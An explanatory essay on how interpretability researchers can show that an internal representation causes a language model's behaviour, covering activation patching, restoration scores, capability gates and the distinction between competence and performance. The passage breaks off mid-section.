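# How to show that an internal representation causes a language model's behaviour

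## What is being claimed when a representation is said to drive a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers and then a score for every word or word fragment that could follow. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies those intermediate numbers to explain the model's behaviour. Many of its papers claim that some pattern inside the model represents a concept, such as truth or danger, and that this pattern causes the model's behaviour. Developers would like to rely on such claims. If a pattern represents the model's assessment that a request is dangerous, they can monitor or adjust it before the model acts. But if it represents something else that happened to accompany danger in the researchers' examples, monitoring or adjusting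 it will fail when only one of the two is present.

### Activations, directions and probes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, at every token position, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what an early layer contributes can remain available to later ones. The contributions come from attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward networks, which transform the vector at each position on its own.

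An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. A representation is a pattern in activations that, according to the researcher, stands for something and is available to later computation. Researchers most often propose a direction, which is a fixed vector v in the space of possible activations. If v has length one, the dot product a·v measures how far an activation a extends along it, and researchers read that number as the strength of a feature, such as how positive a film review is. They usually find a direction from examples. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a family of methods in which the researcher writes sets of inputs related to a concept, collects the activations and computes the direction from them. The simplest version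 subtracts the average activation on inputs that lack the property from the average on inputs that have it.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher might run a thousand film reviews through a model, save the activations at one layer, fit a probe on eight hundred of them, and test whether it can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones in the other two hundred. The researcher uses the model only to produce the activations.

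### Changing the model while it runs

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction. To ablate a direction, represented by a unit vector v, the researcher either replaces the activation a with a − (a·v)v, which leaves nothing along v, or sets the amount along v to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs, giving a + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the addition.

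Activation patching needs two prompts. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. Let the margin m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose that m is 6 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the margin rises to 3.5, the patch has brought back much of the preference for Paris. The restoration score expresses how much:

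R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here R = (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. R can also fall below 0, when the patch moves the margin in the wrong direction, or rise above 1, when it overshoots. When the clean and corrupted margins are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and R becomes meaningless. A researcher can map where the difference between the two prompts matters by repeating the patch at every layer and position. This is one form of localization, the search for the layer, component, position or direction on which a behaviour depends.

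### An invented case: the risk direction

Suppose researchers give a model choices between two options, such as a sure $50 and a coin flip for $120, and ask it to answer "A" or "B". They average the model's activations over choices where one option is far riskier than the other, subtract the average over choices where the two are about equally risky, and call the result the risk direction. When they steer with this direction at a middle layer, the model picks the safer option more often, and they report that a representation of risk drives the model's caution. Many real papers use the same kind of reasoning.

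At least two rival explanations fit the result equally well. One is a task-state explanation, in which the signal encodes the current task, format or answer. If the safer option was always listed first, for example, the direction may only prepare the model to answer "A". The other is a persona explanation, in which the direction may select the character of a cautious adviser, which leads to the safe choices.

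### What "drives" means

To say that a representation drives a behaviour is to say that it causes the behaviour. The account of causation that best suits experimental work is the interventionist one, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents it as an alternative to a related formulation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must set the value of X and override whatever normally sets it. It must also affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y.

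A barometer shows why the conditions matter. Its needle falls before a storm, so it predicts storms well, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Lowering the air pressure to move the needle might also change the weather, but that would not make the needle a cause of the change, because the air pressure would have affected the weather directly, not through the needle.

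When X affects Y along several routes and the question concerns only one of them, the researcher has to hold the other routes fixed while changing X. For example, an activation at layer 10 of a transformer can affect the answer through many later attention heads. To measure its effect through one head, a researcher can freeze the outputs of the other heads at the values they had before the activation was changed.

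Woodward (2015) defends the account as a contribution to methodology, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. Interpretability researchers need only the methodology, since their practical concern is which experiment would support a causal claim. Language models are unusually well suited to such experiments because a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the same prompt with the same weights, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

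This ease can mislead, because intervening on a vector may not change the representation it is meant to capture. If the invented team adds v to the activations and the choices change, then v affects the choices. But if v also contains a readiness to answer "A", adding it affects the choices by a route that has nothing to do with risk, just as lowering the air pressure affects the weather without going through the barometer needle. So the experiment can satisfy Woodward's conditions for "this vector affects the choice" without satisfying them for "the representation of risk affects the choice".

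### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round such refusals.)

| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
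|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | An outside reader can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing activations change how often the model refuses? | A change at this point alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new jailbreaks |
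| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | On that run, that change would have produced a refusal | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues explain why with an example of confounding. Suppose that activations at some layer predict refusal almost perfectly. This could be because the layer causes refusal, or because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal by separate paths. Further prediction cannot distinguish these two cases, but intervening on the layer can.

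The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder to see and more open to dispute. In Pearl's scheme, answering a counterfactual question takes three operations: infer from the observed run whatever else determined its outcome, make the change, then compute forward with those other factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching performs only the change and lacks the causal model that the other two operations require. One could object that a language model has no hidden circumstances to infer, so rerunning it with the same prompt, weights and random seed but one altered activation seems to be the counterfactual. The objection has some force for claims about the activation itself, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open research question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. It has much less force for claims about concepts.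 To say "had the model assessed this option as less risky, it would have taken it", one needs an account of which change to the activations would lower the model's assessment of risk and change nothing else, and patching does not provide that account.

### Estimands and equivalence classes

Even at the right level, evidence can fit more than one answer. Joshi and colleagues describe this using terms from statistics and causal inference, including "estimand", which means the exact quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it. For a probe, the estimand is how well a probe of that kind can predict the property from the activations. For a steering experiment, it is the change in some measured output when αv is added. Many disputes involve two different estimands under one name. For example, two papers may both report that a model "encodes" a concept when one measured prediction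 and the other measured an effect.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using the available interactions with the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, so "magnetised" and "not magnetised" belong to the same class until someone tests the filings with a magnet. In the invented case, "the direction carries risk", "the direction prepares the answer A" and "the direction selects a cautious adviser" form one equivalence class, because all three predict that steering will produce more safe choices on the team's prompts. More prompts of the same kind will only make the team more certain of the steering effect. To split the class, the team needs a prompt on which the three accounts predict different things, and the simplest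 one puts the safer option second.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often published claims are stronger than their evidence. They gathered 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 grade each claim twice, once for the causal level of its method and once for the causal level of its wording. "Predicts" counted as association and "mediates" as intervention, while "encodes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid grade, the wording was at a higher level than the method. The gap was one level in most of these cases, and two levels in 12.4% of all graded claims.

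The exact figure deserves little weight. It falls to 47.0% if one treats phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless convention. Seven language models that graded the same claims agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 on the gap between wording and method (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A claim that its paper carefully qualifies elsewhere also gets the same grade as one that is never qualified. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured wording, and that the result is no evidence against the findings. The result does support the view that readers cannot infer what researchers did from verbs such as "encodes" or "controls".

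### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "a representation of risk drives the model's choice" combines at least four claims, each of which can be true or false somewhat independently of the others.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone with access to the activations could work out from them which option is riskier. A good probe can show this, but the model may not use the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews work on the idea that models store concepts as directions, finds that the literature often conflates presence with use. It distinguishes the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output), and points out that probing alone cannot establish use. For example, a model might compute the riskiness of each option at layer 15 as a by-product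 of reading the prompt, then choose on different grounds, such as which option has the shorter description.

Even if an intervention shows that the model uses the signal, it does not prove that the signal carries risk rather than something correlated with risk. Both rivals to the risk direction are compatible with the model using the vector, but they give different accounts of what the vector carries. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of honesty and formality. If the honest texts in a researcher's sample are also the more formal ones, a direction that separates honest from dishonest texts separates formal from informal texts equally well, and the data cannot show which label is correct. They suggest that a label such as "honesty" belongs to a direction together with the set of examples used to find it, and that only further sets, in which honesty and formality vary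 separately, can justify using the label without that qualification.

The last claim is that the finding applies to the model's choices in general, as the phrase "the model's choice" suggests. The invented team tested only choices about small sums of money. The direction could carry risk, and the model could use it, only in gambles with dollar amounts. Choices between two medical treatments, or between two ladders to climb, might depend on other activations. In causal inference, the problem of determining when a causal relation established in one setting also holds in another is called transportability. A successful experiment on one set of prompts does not show whether the relation holds on other kinds of prompts.

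Papers often go further and call something "the" mechanism for a behaviour, which implies that no other part of the model could produce it. Joshi and colleagues note that a patching result does not show this, since several pathways may each be enough on its own.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

Philosophers have drawn the same distinctions in their work on mental representation. One long tradition explains representation in terms of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. A probe is a natural tool on this view because it measures how much information a set of activations carries about some property of the world.

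Most writers require a representation to do more than carry information. The criteria that recur in discussions of language models come from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input while a system performs a task. The pattern must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property by indicating that it is present when it is not.

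The possibility of error distinguishes a representation from a mere sign such as smoke, which is not mistaken when there is no fire. A map can be wrong, and when a walker follows a wrong map into a bog, the map's error explains the route. Similarly, if the risk direction represents risk, it should sometimes misrepresent it, and the model's choice should then be wrong in the same way. For example, a gamble described in the soothing language of a savings brochure might register as safe along the direction, and the model should then choose it as it would the safe option.

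*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's criteria. The first is that they make representation relative to a task, so showing that a pattern represents risk in one task establishes nothing about the next, and explanations lose generality. The second is that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so criteria for diagnosing representation can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal states count as beliefs, also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

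These objections matter less when testing a causal claim than they do for a theory of mind. Relativity to a task is a weakness in a definition, but it accurately describes what an experiment on one task has shown, and researchers can leave the wider claim until they have run wider tests. Whatever place misrepresentation has in the definition, it gives researchers a reason to look for prompts on which the signal is wrong. Those prompts can distinguish a model that responds to the signal from one that responds to the facts by some other path, because the two give the same answer whenever the signal and the facts agree.

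Researchers in different fields also mean different things by "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes four properties an internal state may have. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later processing can use, and the system may actually use it. The format condition explains why interpretability researchers prefer simple probes. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify any object in view, but only a very complicated decoder could do so, so few people would say that the retina represents objects.

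In their survey, Baker and colleagues then sort uses of "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, any state that carries information is a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle level requires useful information or a usable format, and the strictest requires a causal role in what the system does. They don't treat any level as better than the others, since each suits some research. But a claim that a representation drives a behaviour uses the strictest sense, and a probe, however accurate, provides evidence only for the other two. A representation can be wrong only at the levels above the most permissive one. If a state responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, then at the most permissive level it represents faces-or-sockets and is never wrong. To call its response to a socket an error, one has to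 say what the state is for, or show that it led the system to treat the socket as a face.

Proving that a state causes a behaviour does not settle what the state represents. The optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey. Researchers still debate whether its activity represents "food" or "small moving object", because the two nearly always coincide in a pond. Baker and colleagues compare two ways of changing how a frog catches prey. A stroke can do it, and so can stimulating exactly the right neurons, which might make the frog snap at a worm that is not there. Both cause a change in behaviour, but only the stimulation works through what the neurons represent. Similarly, when a researcher adds a large enough vector to a language model's activations and sees more cautious answers, the vector may have worked through what the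 activations represent, or it may have disrupted the model as a stroke disrupts a brain.

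## Why must the model pass a behavioural test before anyone looks inside it?

The invented team has to show that the model is cautious about risk before it can say what causes that caution. Suppose the model, without steering, picks the safer option in 52 of 100 choices, and picks it just as often when the gambles are riskier. Its choices then do not depend on risk, so no representation of risk can explain them. The team could still compute a direction that separates the risky prompts from the others, because the prompts contain different numbers, and adding that direction could still change the answers. But this would only show what adding the direction does, not why the model chooses as it does without steering.

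A capability gate is a behavioural test that the model must pass, at a threshold researchers fix in advance, before they attempt localization. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods of locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that for an analysis of the mechanism to be meaningful, the model should generally perform the task well on both the original prompts and the altered prompts that supply the patches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the same assumption when it defines the clean prompt in activation patching as one where the behaviour occurs. A patch cannot restore a behaviour that does not occur on the clean prompt.

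A model that fails the behavioural test may still have the representation, because a model can represent information that its behaviour does not show. The causal claim is then "not tested" rather than "not supported".

### What a weak behaviour does to the restoration score

The restoration score R is the rise in the margin that a patch produces, divided by the gap D between the clean and corrupted margins. An error of size e in the patched margin shifts R by e/D, so the same error matters more when the clean and corrupted margins are close together. With a clean margin of 3.0, a corrupted margin of −1.0 and a patched margin of 2.0, D is 4 and R is 3/4 = 0.75. An error of 0.1 in the patched margin then shifts R by only 0.025. If the clean margin is 0.2 and the corrupted margin is 0.1, as they might be for a model that barely distinguishes the two prompts, D is 0.1 and the same error shifts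 R by 1.0, which is the full difference between a patch that does nothing and one that fully restores the behaviour.

Errors in the other two margins are more serious because they change D. If the true clean margin were 0.1 instead of 0.2, D would be zero and R would be undefined. If the true corrupted margin were 0.3, D would be negative, and a patch that raised the margin above 0.3 would get a negative score.

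These errors come from the choice of prompts, since a model that runs twice on the same prompt gives nearly identical scores. Another wording, or another hundred items, would have given slightly different margins. Averaging over items helps only if the researcher averages the margins first and then divides. If nine items each have an R of 0.5 and a tenth, with a tiny denominator, has an R of 20, the ten scores average 2.45, which is not close to any of them.

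Some researchers set a minimum size for the denominator and don't compute a score below it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) tested whether information that a probe can read from a model also affects the model's answers. The study set such a minimum and required in advance that at least 25 of its 50 test cases clear it. Only 11 did, so the study recorded a failure. On those 11 cases, the average score was about 0.8 at three of the five sites tested. A paper that reported only the measurable cases would have described a strong effect based on about a fifth of its data.

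The same problem also affects scores for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit with a ratio of the same form as R. The numerator is the margin the circuit produces alone minus the margin of a model with every component ablated. The denominator is the full model's margin minus that same ablated margin. When the full model does hardly better than the ablated one, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes as unstable as R.

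### Why keeping only the correct answers is not enough

Analysing only the items that a model answers correctly is sensible when the model already performs well, but when it performs poorly, many of those answers are correct by luck. Mueller and colleagues use such a filter in part of their benchmark, dropping every item on which the model gets the original prompt or any of its altered versions wrong.

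Suppose that a model solves a share s of the items in a two-option task and picks an answer at random for the rest. Its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2a − 1. At 60% accuracy, the model solves 20% of the items and gets another 40% right by chance, so two thirds of its correct answers are luck. At 90% accuracy, it solves 80% and gets another 10% right by chance, so one ninth of its correct answers are luck. In general, random picks between two options are wrong as often as they are right, so there are as many lucky answers as wrong ones, and luck accounts for (1 − a)/a of the correct answers.

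Requiring the model to answer both prompts of a pair correctly rules out some lucky guesses, because a model that is guessing gets both right only a quarter of the time. The table assumes that the model either can answer both prompts of a pair or guesses on both, and that its guesses are independent.

| Accuracy on single prompts | Items the model knows | Luck among correct single answers | Luck among pairs with both answers correct |
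|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 6% |

At 60% accuracy, half of the pairs that pass even the stricter filter do so by luck. Averaging patching results over all the surviving pairs would mix the effects of a real mechanism with those of whatever influenced the model's guesses.

Lucky guesses make up a smaller share of correct answers when there are more options, because each guess is less likely to be right. With k options and accuracy a, that share is (1 − a)/((k − 1)a). The small model Gemma-2 2B scored 59% on the harder of the benchmark's two sets of four-option science questions, so by this formula about 23% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

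A model may not guess at random on items it can't solve, and this can make the problem worse. Suppose that it always answers "A" on those items, and that "A" is correct for half of all items. At 60% accuracy on 100 items, it solves 20, ten with the answer "A" and ten with the answer "B", and gets another 40 right because the answer happens to be "A". Keeping only the items it got right turns a balanced set into one where 50 of the 60 items have the model's default answer.

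A model can also have a partial method that works on some items and fails on others. When two-digit numbers are added, the last digits sum to ten or more in 45% of cases, so a model that never carried the one would still get 55% of the sums right. Keeping only its correct answers would remove every sum that needs a carry. Mueller and colleagues use addition to look for a "carry the one" variable inside two models: Gemma-2 2B, which gets 65% of additions right, and Llama-3.1 8B, which gets 96% right. They change the proposed variable inside the model and count how often the output is what the carrying method predicts. The best match was 44% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. The weaker result could mean that Gemma does not carry, that it carries unreliably, or that the search was harder because Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time. Gemma's accuracy on addition does not help to decide between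 these explanations.

### Building the gate

The behavioural test needs new prompts. Researchers usually adjust the wording of their first prompts until the model behaves as they hoped, so its score on those prompts overstates how reliably it behaves that way. The test should also exclude the prompts used to find the direction. Mueller and colleagues take a similar precaution in their benchmark by keeping a private test set, which for one sentence-completion task contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

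The team can derive the threshold from how much luck it will accept. If luck may account for at most a quarter of the correct answers on a two-option task, then (1 − a)/a must be 1/4 or less, where a is accuracy, so accuracy must be at least 80%. The team has to write this number down before testing the model, because afterwards it could choose a threshold just below the score of whichever task looked most interesting.

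The lower end of the score's confidence interval must clear the threshold, because a model can score high by chance. If a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 50% to 69%. Coin flips would average 50%, so the model may know nothing. If it answers 90 of 100 correctly, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and even at the lower end only about a fifth of the correct answers would be luck. With 100 items and a threshold of 80%, the model needs at least 88 correct answers to pass. More items would narrow the interval, but a model that scores 60% would still fail, since 600 correct out of 1,000 raises the lower end only to 57%.

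These intervals treat the items as independent. If the team makes 100 prompts by putting different numbers into five sentences, and success depends mostly on the sentence, the evidence is closer to five observations than to 100.

A high score is not enough if the prompts differ in several ways at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that patching is most informative when the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a controlled way, and the same is true of the behavioural test. For example, the team could offer a sure $50 against a coin flip that pays $120 or nothing, and then against one that pays $65 or $55. Both gambles pay $60 on average, but the second is less risky. Neither choice has a right answer, and the team needs to know whether the model's choice depends on the risk. A cautious model should take the $50 in the first case and the gamble in the second. The team should also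 present each choice in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" fails. A model that answers at random would give the expected answers to all four prompts only one time in 16.

The pair of prompts also determines what the team measures. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

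### Shortcuts and formats

Even a careful pair can let a model pass by using a shortcut. In the example above, only the riskier gamble can pay nothing, so a model that avoids any option containing the word "nothing" would pass. Another pair, in which the risky gamble pays $100 or $20, would reveal this shortcut. The team should also calculate the scores of simple strategies, such as always choosing the first option, the shorter one or the most common answer, and set the threshold above the highest score.

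In one task in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), language models had to name the typical colour of an object. Nadaf trained a probe to test whether the activations contained the answer. The correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time on all six models. A second probe, trained on the same activations but with the answers randomly reassigned, scored 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning which colours were common and ignoring the object. Without the second probe, the study would have reported six false positives. A language model could use the same shortcut to pass a behavioural test that has few possible answers.

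Format can also change the result a lot. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are directions meant to make a model perform a task without seeing examples of it. To get the vector for a task such as forming plurals, Nadaf ran 15 inputs with five worked examples before each, ran the same 15 inputs without examples, and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first group's. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations on a new prompt should make the model perform the task. The study covers 12 tasks, each in eight wordings, on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

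With steering, the base version of Llama-3.1 8B formed every plural correctly in six of the eight wordings, but only 16% of them when the prompt had the form "X in plural form is". For antonyms, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 92%. Format also matters without steering. The base Mistral model gave the right antonym 2% of the time with no examples and 68% of the time after five. The instruction-tuned Gemma model got worse with examples, naming a word's first letter 15% of the time, down from 41% without them. A behavioural test that uses a single wording could therefore pass or fail the same model on the same task. The team should test several wordings, report each one, and run the localization only on formats the model passed.

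A score below chance suggests a format problem. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, scored 6% on simple four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The model was probably not producing answer letters at all.

### How published studies set the threshold

In practice, the test is looser than the procedure above. Mueller and colleagues ask that the model perform "well", which leaves room for judgement, and they don't select cases by a single accuracy cutoff. Their main circuit results include Llama-3.1 8B on the "Mary and John" task, at 71% accuracy, but leave out Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the easier science questions, at 73%.

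Nadaf includes a task in the activation-patching analysis for a given model only if accuracy with steering, averaged over the eight wordings, exceeds 10%. Before running any model, Nadaf recorded a predicted range for steering accuracy on each task, and all 12 observed averages were above it. The study marks six predictions as falsified and the other six as partly confirmed. Nadaf chose writing a word in capitals as a task on which steering would fail, predicting 0 to 5% accuracy, but the average across the six models was 47%. For past tenses, the prediction was 35 to 55% and the result was 91%. Nadaf then decided to admit tasks by measured accuracy instead of redefining which tasks were hard. The failed predictions are a good reason to measure a model's ability rather than guess it. However, they also mean that Nadaf adopted the threshold after seeing results, when it should be set beforehand.

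The 10% threshold has other weaknesses. It allows nine answers in ten to be wrong. It is also the same for every task, although choosing at random among eight colours would score 12.5%. And Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths tried, which raises the figure because the highest of many results is partly due to chance.

The gate measures how well the model performs with steering, not how well it performs unaided. The base Llama model names the right capital for 8% of countries without examples, 84% with five examples and 67% with steering, so the task passes the gate even though the unaided model almost always fails at it. That is reasonable for Nadaf's purpose, which is to find out whether function vectors work, and the score with examples shows that the model has the knowledge. But a claim about what drives the model's ordinary answers to bare prompts would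 need a gate that tests those answers.

The study also does not apply its rule consistently. Ten combinations of task and model average 10% or less, but the table of patching results omits only five of them. One that it includes is naming the category a thing belongs to, on the base Llama model, where steering averages 8.5% but patching recovers 80%. Steering accuracy was 40% in one wording, 14% in another and 4% or less in the other six, so the task fails on its average but passes on its best wording. Researchers should therefore fix in advance both the threshold and the statistic it applies to.

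The patching results show why the behavioural test is needed. On the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, patching recovered nothing at any layer in any of the five models with a score. Steering on this task succeeded at most 20% of the time, so there was very little for a patch to recover, yet Nadaf takes such zeros as evidence that hard tasks have no localized computation. On translation from English to Spanish, steering succeeded between 80% and 91% of the time, and patching still recovered 20% or less on every model. This result is far more informative because the behaviour was present, and it counts against Nadaf's conclusion that the easy tasks are the localized ones.

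Nadaf found that a behavioural test was a much better guide to where steering would work than a reading of the activations. The study read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer to see which words already score highly there. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens found the answer at no layer, contrary to Nadaf's expectation. The reverse happened in only three. On country capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy with the best wording, while the correct answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time. A more powerful probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. The behavioural test measured the model's accuracy without steering or examples. Across tasks, this accuracy had a correlation of between 0.72 and 0.87 with steering accuracy, depending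 on the model, so this simple test would have predicted fairly well where steering would work.

### The argument from neuroscience

Passing a behavioural test shows that a behaviour is reliable, but the behaviour may still not be what its name implies. Neuroscientists have debated this problem for longer than interpretability researchers have. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that in most cases researchers should analyse a behaviour before studying how the brain implements it.

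Their clearest example of what goes wrong is the mirror neuron. These cells in a monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that the firing means the monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, so researchers were treating an interpretation as a result. The invented team could make the same mistake by concluding that the model "understands risk" because the risk direction is active both when the model chooses between gambles and when it reads about someone else's gamble. The team would first need a test that a model without such understanding would fail. Likewise, if the team calls the model "cautious", the model should still take a gamble when the payoff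 is high enough, because a model that refuses every gamble may only be avoiding the word "coin".

Krakauer and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and recorded activity across the chip, but none of their methods recovered its known design. According to Krakauer and colleagues, part of the problem was that the "behaviour" consisted of ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. They suggest an engineer would make more progress by first studying the game and working out what the chip has to do. This is plausible, but Jonas and Kording did not test it, since they did not try the same methods with a better account of the behaviour.

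Research on hearing gives more direct support. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound from the small difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Signals from each ear would travel along delay lines to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together, and which cell responded would indicate the sound's direction. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the circuit without the proposal. Gerbils solve the same problem differently. So a behavioural test can show that there is something to explain without showing what explains it, and two language models may pass the same test by different mechanisms.

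Not everyone accepts that behaviour should come first. Krakauer and colleagues cite John Bickle as arguing that molecular biology and its techniques should be the model for understanding in neuroscience. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, György Buzsáki objects that researchers take terms such as "attention" from philosophy, assume that they name real things, and then search the brain for something that matches. He would start with the brain and derive the vocabulary for behaviour from it. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* replies to him and rejects giving the brain this priority. The two sides are closer than they may seem, since Buzsáki cites Krakauer and colleagues among those who have addressed the same issue. Parada and Rossi (2018), in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, observe that a sceptic could call many of the ideas old, but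 that not all brain scientists practise them. The review *Neuroscience of Behavior* concludes that neither behavioural science nor neuroscience is sufficient alone.

Buzsáki's objection is reasonable for language models, which may not divide up situations as people do. A model could respond to some mixture of risk, unfamiliar wording and large numbers that English has no word for, and a team that tested only for human categories would miss it. This is a good reason to explore a model's activations without requiring a behavioural test first, and to look for directions that affect the output before deciding what they are for. But once a team claims that a representation of risk drives cautious choices, it still needs a behavioural test, because "risk" and "cautious" are the team's own terms and the claim is true only if the model's behaviour fits them.

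## Can a model hold a representation that its behaviour does not show?

The model in the invented case could still represent risk even though it fails the behavioural test. It may have answered "A" every time because of the question's wording, and a better wording might have revealed its caution. The test may have required another skill that the model lacks, such as comparing two long descriptions. Or something in the prompt may have suppressed an ability that the model shows elsewhere. A critic could therefore object that using the test as a strict gate makes the team give up too early to find out.

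Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it in a particular situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who usually speaks only one of their languages, so an observer would have to prompt them in the right way to find out that they know the other. A critic can use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test, so a claim of hidden competence needs its own evidence.

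### Task demands

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for whatever makes a test hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects they hear named, although they cannot yet talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a less demanding and a more demanding version of the same test. In the less demanding test of word prediction, for example, they measured the probability the model gave to the last word of a passage. In the more demanding one, they first asked the model which word was most likely to come next. On number puzzles, the less demanding version only required the model to give the right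 option a higher probability than the wrong ones, while the more demanding version required it to write the answer.

The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The link between gap and model size was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the Pythia family, the gap changed little with size on several of the tests. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

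These models are now old, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is in current models. But the study suggests that a team can switch to a less demanding behavioural test if it suspects its current one is too demanding. The team wouldn't need to look inside the model, because both versions of each test measure the model's outputs.

### Knowledge that a probe can read but the model does not produce

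Other researchers make the stronger claim that activations contain knowledge the outputs don't show. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On trivia questions, the probe for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's outputs.

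They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model was usually wrong. These gains look large because the researchers grouped the questions by the model's errors, so its accuracy in those groups had to be low. On a new kind of task, the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities, so they may have learned something specific to each task instead of a general signal of truth.

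Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined hidden knowledge more exactly. For each question, they take a set of plausible answers and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher:

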